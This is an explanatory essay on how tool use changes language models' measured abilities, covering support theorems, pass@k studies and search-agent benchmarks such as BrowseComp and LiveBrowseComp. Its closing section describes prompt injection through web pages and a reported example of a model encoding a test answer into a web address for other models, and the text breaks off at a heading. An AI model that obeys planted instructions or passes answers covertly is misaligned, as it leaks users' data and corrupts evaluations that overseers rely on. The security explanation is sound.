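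To prove a strict expansion, Lin and Xu also have to show that a model with a tool keeps every solution it had without one. They argue that the model can always ignore the tool and write what it would have written anyway. The conclusion is nearly trivial for exact support, since every text is possible, but it does not follow when a solution's probability must exceed a threshold. A model that calls its tool in half of its attempts writes any given tool-free solution about half as often. A solution with a probability of 0.0015 then drops to 0.00075, below the threshold of 0.001.

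The theorem needs only one threshold and one family of problems, so choosing them well can repair the proof. For instance, if the model always calls the oracle, every text-only version contains a guess and none reaches the threshold. But this doesn't show that adding a tool is harmless in general.

In practice, giving a model access to a tool sometimes lowers its accuracy. Cheng and colleagues saw this when they merely offered Qwen3-30B-Thinking a Python interpreter, and the drop did not disappear with repeated attempts. The share of BeyondAIME problems it solved within four attempts fell from 79% to 68%, and the 4B version's share fell from 66% to 62%. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* reports that frontier models' accuracy on AIME problems classed as simple fell by an average of 24% when they had tools. A model could ignore its tool and do as well as before, but ordinary training does not guarantee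 that it will.

The random oracle is also artificial, because its output has no pattern that reasoning could exploit. By contrast, a text-only model can work out 17 × 23 without guessing. The proof therefore shows that some problems are beyond text-only models, but not that any particular competition problem is one of them. Lin and Xu describe the oracle as an idealisation of cryptographic hash functions such as SHA-256, but SHA-256 follows published steps that a model could in principle work through in words if it had enough room and made no mistakes.

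### Programs too long to write out in words

Lin and Xu's second argument is that a few tokens of code can specify a computation too long for a model to write out in its context window. Suppose a problem requires checking ten million cases. A Python loop over all of them takes a few dozen tokens. Writing out each check in words, at ten tokens per case, would take 100 million tokens, and a context window of 128,000 tokens would be full after 12,800 cases.

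To make this precise, they group trajectories that carry out the same basic algorithm and treat each group $[y]$ as one strategy. A strategy is in a model's feasible support under a budget of $B$ tokens if the model can carry it out at least once within that budget:

$$[y] \in \mathrm{supp}_B(M) \iff \exists\, y' \in [y] \text{ with } M(y' \mid x) > 0 \text{ and } \mathrm{cost}(y') \le B$$

The token budget covers the prompt, the model's output, and the tool's input and output. For any budget, some problem is large enough that working it out in text exceeds the budget but solving it with a program does not. Lin and Xu conclude that the feasible support of a text-only model is strictly smaller than that of a model with tools.

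This argument is closer to real mathematics than the oracle argument, but it applies to strategies rather than problems. For example, a text-only model cannot add the integers from 1 to 10,000,000 one at a time, but it can get the sum, 50,000,005,000,000, in one line with the formula $n(n+1)/2$. A tool helps most when no such shortcut exists or the model cannot find one.

A short program may still need a lot of input or take too long to run. One of Lin and Xu's examples is a system of 1,000 linear equations with 1,000 unknowns, which a single library call can solve. That call is short only if the million coefficients are already in the sandbox or follow from a formula. If the model has to read or type them, they count towards the budget, and neither version fits. The budget also doesn't include running time. A loop over $10^{30}$ cases is as short to write as a loop over ten million, but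 it will never finish.

Text-only reasoning usually fails long before it runs out of room. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, gave twelve models puzzles in which they had to rearrange a row of items by swapping neighbours. One wrong swap ruins the result. For GPT-4o, they fitted this limit on the probability of completing $d$ steps without an error:

$$P \le e^{-0.02d \,-\, 0.0005d^2}$$

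The first term represents a constant risk at every step, and the second a risk that grows as the chain gets longer. The limit is 78% at 10 steps, 51% at 22 and 11% at 50. Across the main models, accuracy fell below 50% after 19 to 31 steps, and that many steps would take up only a tiny part of a context window.

On puzzles that needed more than 20 steps, the models solved 17–42% alone and 76–94% with a program that finds the exact answer. The program solves the whole puzzle, so this difference is the most that such a tool could add. The remaining failures came from badly formatted requests and mistakes in reading or copying results. The researchers attribute the models' decline on long puzzles to how attention works, partly because training an 8B model on 5,000 worked examples improved its score by only 0.9 points. A result from one small model is weak evidence for a fixed limit, and the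 newest model they tested was Claude Opus 4.5.

*T1* (2025) gives a different theoretical reason why tools help, which is that they reduce how much a model has to memorise. To check whether $a + b = c$ from memory, a model needs a table of sums whose information content grows with the cube of the range of numbers. If a tool does the check, the model doesn't need to memorise any of the table. The reduction would be much smaller for a model that had learned the rule for carrying digits, but the argument still applies to facts that follow no rule.

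### From computation to search

Search is mostly about such facts. In an appendix, Lin and Xu extend their proof to search engines, with the retrieved text $r$ taking the place of the oracle's output. How hard that text is to guess depends on its entropy $H$, the number of bits of uncertainty that remain given the question $x$ and the query $q$. If all the possibilities are equally likely, a text-only model guesses the right one with probability

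$$2^{-H(r \mid q, x)}$$

Suppose a user asks a model for the seven-digit catalogue number of a museum object, and the number is not in the training data. There are ten million possible numbers, or about 23 bits of uncertainty, and one search can find the right one. Lin and Xu call this extension informal, and apply the same reasoning to programs that check answers, external memory and games.

However, the exact wording of a web page is much harder to guess than the fact the model needs from it. In the Uranus example, no model could reproduce the page about Hanover word for word, but the model only has to name the river. If it chose at random among eight German rivers, it would almost certainly say "Leine" at least once in 256 attempts. The question would then count as solvable without search if the test is one success in many attempts. Tools most clearly widen what a model can solve when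 the answer is specific, has many plausible alternatives and is missing from the model's parameters, such as a figure published after training ended.

The oracle is also correct by definition, whereas a search engine can return wrong results. Lin and Xu point out that their argument does not require a query to return the same result every time. But a larger support includes new wrong answers as well as new right ones, and the model still has to tell them apart.

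### The experiment with Qwen3-8B

To test the theory, Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B with Python on their 10,000 problems and compared it with a text-only model. They gave both models two years of AIME problems and 512 of the hardest problems in Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level questions. Each model made up to 256 attempts per problem, with at most 16,384 tokens per attempt. The table gives the share of problems each model solved at least once in k attempts (pass@k).

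| Test | Text only, 1 attempt | With Python, 1 attempt | Text only, 256 attempts | With Python, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 78.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8% | 68.4% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Omni-MATH, 512 problems | 35.9% | 51.3% | 68.4% | 82.0% |

Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the gaps at 256 attempts amount to two problems in one year and three in the other. The Omni-MATH result is stronger. The model with Python solved as many problems there in eight attempts as the text-only model did in 256. At 256 attempts, 15.4% of the problems (79) were solvable only with Python and 1.8% (nine) only without it. The gap between the two models shrank just from about 15 points to about 14 as attempts increased, whereas one would expect it to close if Python only made the model more reliable.

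Lin and Xu also asked whether the gain was limited to problems that suit computation. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated each problem from 1 (fundamentally abstract) to 5 (a direct application of a textbook algorithm), based on the problem and an outline of its solution. The model with Python had its largest lead on the most computational problems, but it still led by about 9 points at 256 attempts on problems rated 2.5 or below.

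The published examples suggest how tools widen what a model can solve. In one, the model turned a geometry problem into an equation and wrote a program to test all 10,000 pairs of side counts. In another, it used code to find the roots of several cubic equations before settling on an answer. Lin and Xu present the second example as exploration that led to a rigorous proof.

That proof contains an error, though the final answer is $\sqrt{3}$, as the experiment required. The problem asks for the largest $\lambda$ such that, for any positive numbers $p, q, r, s$, at least one of two cubic equations has a root $a + bi$ with $|b| \ge \lambda|a|$. The model claims that every non-real root of the first equation has a ratio $|b|/|a|$ above $\sqrt{3}$. With $p, q, r, s$ equal to 1, 2, 3 and 4, the first equation is

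$$z^3 + 4z^2 + 6z + 4 = 0$$

and its roots are $-2$ and $-1 \pm i$. The non-real roots have a ratio of 1. The model had overlooked that $a$ can be negative.

A test that grades only final answers counts this attempt as a success. *From Proof to Program* (2025) reports the same problem more generally. Access to a code interpreter raised final-answer accuracy by up to 19.3 points, but the models often relied too heavily on its output and reasoned less thoroughly. The 9-point gain on abstract problems therefore means that the model found more correct answers with Python, but not necessarily more valid arguments.

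### What the text-only model was

Lin and Xu describe their text-only baseline inconsistently. In the set-up, they describe two trained models, one with Python and one text-only. But in the pass@k comparison, they label the model with Python as trained by reinforcement learning and the text-only model simply as "Qwen3 8B", which suggests the version before this training. In the appendix with the full scores, they call it only the pure-text model, so it remains unclear whether it was trained.

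If the text-only model had no further training, the comparison does not separate the effect of Python from that of training on 10,000 problems. That training could also have taught the model to finish within 16,384 tokens. The difference in training would matter most for single-attempt scores. At 256 attempts, a baseline without further training may be no weaker, since Wu and colleagues found that text-only training tends to lose more solvable questions than it gains.

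*Learning to Use Tools* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison on Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. Both models received the same reinforcement learning budget, but only one had a tool. The tool raised the share of problems solved on the first attempt from 50.6% to 56.6%, and the share solved within 16 attempts from 66.6% to 74.0%. The gap again did not close with more attempts, which supports Lin and Xu. But 16 attempts are too few to show what a model can never solve, and Countdown is mostly arithmetic, where a tool should help.

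The strongest contrary evidence comes from models that use code to examine images. In *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested two such models, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, with and without their tools. They also trained a separate model that reasoned only in text. Of the problems DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93.2% were also solvable in at least one of the two set-ups without tools. For Thyme the figure was 96.0%.

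When DeepEyesV2 called a tool, its answer changed from wrong to right in 9.3% of cases and from right to wrong in 9.4%, compared with the same model's answers without tools. In one example, the model was asked to name the material of a glove in a photograph, and it wrote code that displayed the original image again without cropping or enlarging it.

A problem counted as solvable without tools if either text-only set-up solved it, so each problem had two chances to be solved without tools. Still, the result fits the theory better than it first appears, because Lin and Xu's proof requires the tool to return something the model could not produce itself. Displaying an image already in the model's context returns nothing new.

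### Whether training finds the new solutions

Lin and Xu write that tools break the "invisible leash", but the proof does not quite show this. It compares a model with a tool to a model without one. The leash is about what training can add to a given model. Training changes the probabilities of the model's own tokens, while the tool works the same way before and after. The original theorem therefore still applies if both models have the tool:

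$$\mathrm{supp}(p_{\text{tool, trained}}) \subseteq \mathrm{supp}(p_{\text{tool, base}})$$

The tool makes more solutions available to the base model, and training can then make those solutions more likely. Some later work treats the broader claim as settled. For example, *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) cites it as a reason to add tools but does not test it.

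*Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (2026) measured how often code let Qwen3-4B-Thinking solve problems that it failed in plain text. Before any training, the researchers inserted hints that encouraged the model to use code. For 36% of the training problems, at least one attempt with code succeeded where the attempts in plain text had failed. Some of these successes may reflect the extra attempts. Cheng and colleagues found that the model averaged only 0.07 calls per attempt without such hints, so ordinary training would rarely have found these solutions.

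Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested the effect of training by giving both the base model and the trained model a search tool. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions and gave each model 64 attempts per test question, with up to five searches per attempt. Each search covered only ten paragraphs. The table shows how many of the 100 questions in each category each model solved at least once.

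| Questions | Base model | After reinforcement learning | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what a search agent can do, but the numbers are too small to support that firmly. On the mathematics questions, the trained model gained three and lost three, so a few questions can switch by chance. The base model also has a 27% chance of failing all 64 attempts at a question it answers correctly 2% of the time. On questions where the second search depends on the first, the trained model did slightly worse than the base model on a single attempt (33.5% against 36.3%), which is odd after training that rewards correct answers.

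The comparison with imitation is more convincing. A third model learned from worked examples of the same 200 questions and solved only 73 of the dependent-search questions. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine that the imitation model missed, and the reverse happened only once. The imitation model's searches had also become less varied, with about 15 different query sequences per question, compared with 40 for the base model and 46 after reinforcement learning.

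The study's explanation is close to the pessimistic claim. The base model and the model trained by reinforcement learning both gained little from more than two searches, so training had not taught the model to follow longer chains. Zhai and colleagues describe the effect as reweighting, in which training favours whichever of the base model's existing strategies more often lead to a correct answer.

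## How much tools add to measured performance, and how much was memory

When a model with a search engine answers a question correctly, it may have found the answer on the web, or already had it in its parameters and used the web only to check it. The score is the same either way. To tell the two apart, researchers have to give the same model the same questions with and without tools, or ask about facts it cannot have learned in training.

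### BrowseComp

BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in April 2025, has 1,266 questions with short answers that are easy to check but hard to find on the web. The question writers started from each answer and chose clues that each fit many things but together fit only one. One question asks for a learning institution that held a three-day event in 2002 and a graduation ceremony in 2003, among other clues.

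OpenAI's deep research scored 51.5% on BrowseComp. Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*, a table of published results from 2025, also lists o3 at 49.7%, GPT-5 at 54.9% and ChatGPT agent at 68.9%. By October 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol led Steel.dev's leaderboard with 92.2%. Single-agent scores, from one model working in one loop, were slightly lower, at 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for Sol. Using several agents can add a few points. In Steel.dev's *BrowseComp*, a table from June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.3% alone and 88.5% in a multi-agent set-up.

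OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many developers' models, measured how much the amount of searching matters. In August 2026, it gave Claude Opus 5 the same search provider and varied how many turns the model could spend searching. The model answered 35.8% of the questions correctly with one turn, 66.5% with five and 89.0% with 25, at a cost of about a dollar per question. The one-turn score already includes anything the model remembered, so about 53 points came from allowing more turns. (Some of that may be extra reasoning, or a model with one turn may give up on questions it could have guessed.)

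### Humanity's Last Exam

Tools add less on Humanity's Last Exam, which depends more on specialist knowledge and reasoning. Deep research scored 26.6% in February 2025. By June 2026, the highest scores with tools on AI Stats, a site that collects developers' own figures, were 64.7% for Claude Mythos Preview and 64.5% for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That rise does not measure the effect of tools, because the models also improved.

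Fan and colleagues (2026), in *LiveBrowseComp*, gave six models the exam with and without tools. They counted a question as solved if at least one of four attempts was right (pass@4). Tools added only 5.8 points for MiniMax M2.5, 8.0 for Seed 2.0 and 9.0 for Kimi K2.6. Seed 2.0 solved 50.2% of the questions without tools.

The exam is also losing its place as a leading test. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis' guide to how it ranks models, lists the original exam as a legacy test. The company's current index uses a version named HLE-Diamond.

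### The harness as part of the score

The harness can change a score a great deal even when the model stays the same. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in a game-like environment without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's context management. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* (2026) explains that the standard harness discards the model's reasoning after every move, while the other keeps it.

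OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the launch post, opens with the higher score. The lower one is more useful for comparing companies, because their models all face the same conditions. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, also warns that its closed, deterministic puzzles lack the open-ended complexity of the real world, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026). (OpenAI has since replaced this version of Astra with the one in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.)

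In an earlier case, the test setup changed which company's model came out ahead. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Sol scored 7.8% with the official harness and 38.3% when OpenAI kept Sol's reasoning and used compaction. Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% with the official harness. Whether Sol beats Opus 5 therefore depends on whether its memory of earlier moves counts as part of the model or as outside help. MiniMax had found a similar but smaller effect on BrowseComp, where M2 scored 12.6 points lower without its earlier reasoning.

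The choice of search engine also affects the score. Wizwand's *Web-based Question Answering on BrowseComp-plus* lists GPT-5's scores on BrowseComp-Plus, the version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents, as 57.6% with BM25, 71.7% with an engine that compares meanings, and 78.4% with a commercial search service.

Long tasks that require tools throughout have no closed-book score to compare with. METR, a research organisation, measures task length by how long a skilled human would need, and reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 12 hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that it cannot measure reliably beyond 16 hours with its current tasks.

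### What models answer from memory

In a May 2026 study, Fan and colleagues from the Harbin Institute of Technology and Xiaohongshu tested whether search agents discover answers or confirm what they already know. They first removed every tool. Across six models and four tests, closed-book pass@4 ranged from 20.4% to 62.0% and averaged 38.9%. On BrowseComp, MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of the questions from memory.

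Two models with similar final scores can depend on search to very different degrees. On BrowseComp, tools raised MiniMax M2.5's score by 28.5 points, from 44.5% to 73.0%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 49.4 points, from 20.4% to 69.8%.

Pass@4 makes the closed-book scores higher than a user would see with a single attempt. A model with a 10% chance of being right on each attempt has about a 34% chance of being right at least once in four. The closed-book prompt also included an instruction to make a "best educated guess" when uncertain. A correct guess still depends on knowledge, since few people or institutions fit all the clues.

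MiniMax M2.5's score is also odd because the model has 230 billion parameters, the fewest of the open models in the study, yet it answered about twice as many BrowseComp questions from memory as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion. Fan and colleagues attribute closed-book success to broad knowledge of the world, but one would expect the larger model to have more of it. Training on BrowseComp questions, or on very similar ones, could also explain the result, but their experiments do not test for this.

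### Removing the evidence

Fan and colleagues next kept the search tool but deleted the documents that supported the answers from the index. They used BrowseComp-Plus because its labels show which documents support each answer. The remaining documents were either irrelevant or "hard negatives", which look relevant but do not help. The table compares the results with closed-book scores on the same questions, all as pass@4.

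| Model, on BrowseComp-Plus | Closed-book | Search without supporting documents |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

Every model did worse with a useless search engine than with none. Fan and colleagues conclude that the models use search mainly to confirm their own guesses, and call this "intrinsic knowledge dependence". In their view, a robust agent would ignore uninformative results and keep a plausible answer.

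The experiment shows that failed searches are harmful, but it fits less well with the explanation that models trust their memory and use the web only for confirmation. Such a model should often keep its remembered answer when a search finds nothing, but these models mostly did not. A model that gives up a correct answer because of a misleading document is following evidence, even though the evidence is bad.

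Some of the drop may also come from models declining to answer. The closed-book prompt asked for a guess, whereas the standard search prompt told the model to avoid "unsupported speculation" and to answer once it had enough information. A model that found no support could reasonably report that it had no answer, and the grader would mark this as wrong. If models gave no answer to about three quarters of the questions they could have answered from memory, and did as well as before on the rest, the average would fall from 26.1% to about 6% even if no document misled them. The harness required a final answer when a model reached the limit on steps or context, which would have produced some guesses. The published comparison gives only accuracy, which doesn't distinguish wrong answers from missing ones.

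Access to the missing documents clearly matters. Liu and Zhu (2026) tested some of the same models on BrowseComp-Plus with its full collection in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*. GLM 5.1 answered 74.1% correctly with one attempt per question, about three times its closed-book score with four attempts per question. The harnesses differed, but the gap is much too large to come from the model simply confirming answers it remembered.

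### Forming a guess and checking it

Fan and colleagues traced where the key information in each query first appeared. They classed a query as model-originated if that information came first from the model's own reasoning, and as retrieval-originated if it came first from a search result. More than half of every model's queries were model-originated, and the share rose above 60% later in the search.

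A model-originated query can be a sensible way to search. One of the study's example questions asks for a film made by two production companies, one of them named after a 1970s financial planning method in which every budget starts from zero. A person who recognises zero-based budgeting would search for a film company with that name, and the evidence for the answer does include the website of a company called Zero Based. The search term comes from memory, but it leads to a film the searcher has probably never heard of. The study's definition would count the same query from a model as model-originated.

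A model that guesses and then checks its guesses with tools can also answer many more questions than it could from memory alone. Liu and Zhu describe a question that asks for a state bird and gives clues such as the state's population growth and the height of its capitol building. Kimi K2.6 drew candidate states and capitals from memory, used searches to test each against the clues, and arrived at Idaho and the mountain bluebird. Without tools, it would have had to choose a candidate without checking any of them.

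GLM 5.1 made nearly the same number of searches on this question and got it wrong. One clue mentions a region of a neighbouring country, and the model took this to mean it could look outside the United States. It settled on Uttarakhand in India, explained away the remaining clues and answered with the Himalayan monal. Fan and colleagues' worry about memory-led search is justified in cases like this, where the model stops using the clues to test its guess.

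In the same study, Fan and colleagues found that models often did not use helpful documents. After a search returned supporting evidence, that evidence appeared in the model's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds in only 24.7% to 32.2% of cases, depending on the model. That rate is low, but a model could reasonably leave out a document that repeats what it has already retrieved. Each question has about six relevant documents, and several may contain the same fact. Liu and Zhu found that, once an agent had retrieved its first key document, 57.9% to 74.0% of its later searches brought no new evidence.

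According to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* (2026), Fan and colleagues found that agents mostly use the web to confirm answers they already have. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro's closed-book score on BrowseComp was less than a third of its score with tools. A model can start with its own hypothesis and still need the web to find the answer.

### Questions about the last 90 days

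For the third part of the study, Fan and colleagues built a test, LiveBrowseComp, whose 335 questions depend on facts from the previous 90 days. The facts come from databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports matches and earthquakes. The researchers dropped facts that were likely to change. They also dropped widely reported events, because companies may add those to a model within days.

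Human annotators then wrote multi-step questions about the remaining facts. Other annotators checked the answers and looked for older sources that would make a question answerable without recent information. Fan and colleagues excluded a question if any of three people solved it within 30 minutes.

They tested eleven models. Closed-book, every model scored below 2%. With tools, they scored as follows, averaged over four attempts instead of counting the best of four:

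| Model, with tools | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | −35.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | −28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% | −27.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | −34.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 40.0% | −27.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.4% | 31.7% | −30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% | −23.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6% | 30.5% | −30.1 |
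| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | −32.4 |
| GLM 5.0 | 59.0% | 28.5% | −30.5 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | −13.8 |

Fan and colleagues describe the drop as roughly 25 to 40 points, but in their own scores it ranges from 13.8 to 35.8 points and averages about 29.

The LiveBrowseComp questions might have been harder, so people who had no part in writing the questions tried both tests. They had to search for at least two hours before giving up. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the LiveBrowseComp ones, in similar amounts of time, so the two tests are about equally hard for people with a search engine. Models have an advantage on BrowseComp that disappears when the facts are new, and remembered knowledge is a plausible explanation.

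The number of searches also fits this explanation. On BrowseComp, the models finished many questions after very few search rounds, as one would expect if they already suspected the answer. On LiveBrowseComp, these short searches largely disappeared.

But LiveBrowseComp is also the best evidence in the study that searching works. The models scored almost nothing closed-book and between 28.0% and 43.2% with tools, so at least 26 points came from the tools. A model that could only use search to confirm what it already knew would have scored close to zero. Eight of the eleven models also scored higher than the human searchers, who got 31%.

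The size of each model's drop is harder to attribute to memory. If remembered answers had inflated the BrowseComp scores, the models that remembered most should have fallen furthest. But MiniMax M2.5, which scored 44.5% closed-book on BrowseComp-Plus, fell 32.4 points, only slightly more than GLM 5.0, which fell 30.5 points with less than half that closed-book score. A closed-book test also doesn't measure knowledge that helps without supplying the answer, such as which websites or technical terms to search for.

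Fan and colleagues also ran all their searches through one service. New and obscure pages may be harder to find with it than older ones, which would lower the models' scores on recent facts regardless of what they remembered. The people in the comparison also used web search, and any similar trouble finding new pages did not reduce their success rate.

The study reports that BrowseComp rankings no longer reliably predict rankings on LiveBrowseComp. It gives a rank correlation of 0.74 between the two, against 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, where 1 would mean that the models rank in the same order on both tests. Most of the disagreement comes from DeepSeek v3.2, which came last on BrowseComp and sixth on LiveBrowseComp. The scores in the table give a correlation of 0.77 with that model and 0.92 without it. BrowseComp still seems to rank most models roughly correctly, even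 if its scores overstate how well they search.

### Why searches fail

Liu and Zhu wanted to know whether agents fail because they never find the evidence or because they misuse it. They ran six open models in the same harness on all 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions and used the benchmark's human labels to check every document the models retrieved. "Key documents" in the table contain enough information to work out the answer.

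| Model, on BrowseComp-Plus | Correct | Key documents found | Median searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 52.0% | 33 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 64.2% | 30 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2% | 63.0% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 75.4% | 21 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 78.2% | 22 |
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 78.7% | 14 |

Of the six models, the least accurate searched most and the most accurate searched least. Accuracy correlated strongly (0.99) with the share of relevant documents a model found, although the sample is too small to prove much.

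Comparing agents on the same questions is more convincing because it rules out differences in difficulty. On 366 questions, some agents found a key document and others did not. Those that did were right 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that did not. However, stronger models may find more documents simply because they are better at everything.

Liu and Zhu's 2.2% limits how often agents give a remembered answer after a failed search. They take it as a limit on how often agents answer from memory, but it doesn't count the times an agent remembers an answer and doesn't give it. Fan and colleagues' closed-book results suggest that models know considerably more than they say in this situation. Their 6.2% without supporting documents and Liu and Zhu's 2.2% both suggest that agents rarely give the right answer when they find no support for it.

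Neither experiment can show how an agent found its key document. It may have followed one result to the next, or guessed the answer and searched for it by name. Liu and Zhu acknowledge that their results can't separate skill at writing queries from prior knowledge of what to look for.

The main practical distinction is between a retrieval gap, where a model fails without ever finding a key document, and a utilisation gap, where it finds one and still fails. Retrieval gaps account for 51.6% to 64.1% of errors in five of the six models. In most of these cases the model found no relevant document at all, so it was searching in the wrong area from the start. The exception, Kimi K2.6, had slightly more utilisation gaps than retrieval gaps. It scored almost the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro, but the two models need different improvements.

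All six models used the same search engine, so the differences in what they found came from their queries. Reading the documents was a smaller obstacle than finding them. When Liu and Zhu gave GPT-4o the relevant documents directly, it answered 87.5% of the questions correctly.

Models usually found useful evidence early or not at all. Between 77.5% and 93.6% of searches, depending on the model, added no new evidence. Failed attempts were about two to three times as long as successful ones, but the models found their last new piece of evidence only slightly later. The rest of the attempt was mostly wasted, and it filled the context window with search extracts, which made up 66% to 85% of the text in the window. Tongyi DeepResearch ended 38.0% of its attempts without an answer, nearly always because it had run out of room in its context window.

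An agent that has not found the answer has good reason to keep searching, so long searches do not themselves cause failure. Liu and Zhu estimate that stopping after 20 searches would keep 86% to 92% of each model's accuracy. The estimate assumes that a model would give the same answer if the harness stopped it early, which may be too generous.

The pattern also held in a smaller test on the live web, with 200 BrowseComp questions and four models. GLM 5.1 was again the most accurate, at 64.0%, and made the fewest calls. This part of the evidence is weaker because Liu and Zhu had no human labels and had to ask a language model whether the collected facts were sufficient.

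A model can find fewer of the labelled documents and still score higher. In Wizwand's table, GPT-5 found 79.0% of them with the engine that compares meanings and 48.9% with the commercial service, yet it scored 6.7 points higher with the service. It also made about twice as many searches with the service. The service may have returned more useful extracts, or unlabelled documents that contained the same facts.

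### Judging one's own queries

Part of the retrieval problem seems to be that models stay with a poor query for too long. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Inertia to Objectivity* with 245 sets of search results that three human annotators agreed were irrelevant, so the right response was to search again. Each model saw the same results both in a conversation that showed it making the query itself and as reference material from outside.

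Almost every model did about 15% to 30% better when the search did not appear to be its own. When the search did appear to be its own, the model more often opened a page even though the extracts showed that the search had failed. Zhang and colleagues call this inertia bias. They found that superficial features of the results could not predict which cases changed between the two versions.

The results were identical in both versions, so the bias does not depend on what the model retrieved. But the format of the conversation changed. In the examples that models learn from, opening a page usually follows a search call, and a model may continue that pattern without any attachment to its earlier choice.

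Judging search results without seeing the rest of the attempt helps in practice. Zhang and colleagues built a harness with a separate step for this and another that checks the final reasoning piece by piece. With GPT-4o, the harness raised the GAIA score from 54.9% to 61.8% and cut token use by a third. Without the step that judges search results, the score was 59.4%, or four fewer correct answers out of 165, so most of the improvement came from other parts of the harness. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model that showed almost no bias, which suggests that the bias comes from training and is avoidable in tool loops.

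### Leaked answers

A fixed test becomes less reliable as its questions and answers spread across the web, because a model can then score higher without being better at research. If copies enter the training data, the model can learn the answers, which raises its score without tools. If a search returns a copy during the test, the model can read the answer without solving the question, which raises only its score with tools.

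BrowseComp-Plus prevents models from finding leaked answers while searching, because its search engine covers only a fixed collection of documents. It cannot prevent them from learning the answers in training, since its questions come from BrowseComp and have been public since 2025. LiveBrowseComp avoided both problems when it was new, but that protection is temporary, because the test is now online and later models will learn from data that includes its 90-day window. Fan and colleagues, who published it, keep dated copies so that others can repeat their results, but measuring a new model fairly requires new questions.

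Leaks also make the main finding about memory harder to interpret. Fan and colleagues argue that models can answer old questions through broad knowledge even if the test itself never entered their training data. That is surely true of some questions, but both the facts and the questions in LiveBrowseComp were new. We would therefore expect a closed-book score below 2% whether models had lost the benefit of general knowledge or of leaked answers.

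Testing MiniMax M2.5 closed-book on new questions about old facts would show whether its closed-book BrowseComp score comes from knowledge of the world or from leaked test questions. The score would reflect knowledge if the model still answered around 44% of the new questions. If it answered only a few, much of the score probably came from the leak.

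## From reading the web to acting on it: the incidents of 2026

In the last section's tests, models look for information with a search tool that doesn't change the web. The same loop works with tools that change something outside the model, such as those that send an email, edit a file, publish software or pay a bill. A bad search wastes time or leads to a wrong answer, but a mistake with these tools can affect people who may never have used the model, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

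### Reading tools that can also write

A web tool that only reads is hard to build, because fetching a page can also send a message. The harness fetches a page by sending its address to a server. The model composes that address and can put other text in it, which the server's owner can then read. In its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gives a made-up example in which a model writes the answer to one test question, and a request for the answer to another, into a web address that other models can see.

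Requesting a web page can also change something on the server. By convention it shouldn't, but the server's owner decides what a request does. Opening a link may confirm an order or cancel a subscription. Browser tools can fill in and submit forms, and a Python interpreter with a network connection can do anything over it that other programs can. Whether a tool only reads therefore depends on what it can reach, not just on how the developer describes it.

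### Instructions in the pages a model reads

Reading web pages is itself risky because a model processes them together with the user's request. A sentence on a page can therefore affect the model's next action much as a sentence from the user can. Training can teach a model to treat the two differently, but it doesn't guarantee this. Security researchers use the term prompt injection for instructions that someone plants in material a model will read.

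Suppose a user asks for a summary of hotel reviews, and one review contains a line telling AI systems to recommend that hotel. A model that follows the line gives a biased summary. If the model can also read the user's email and contact outside servers, a similar line could lead it to send private messages to a stranger. The possible harm grows with what the model can do after reading the page.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

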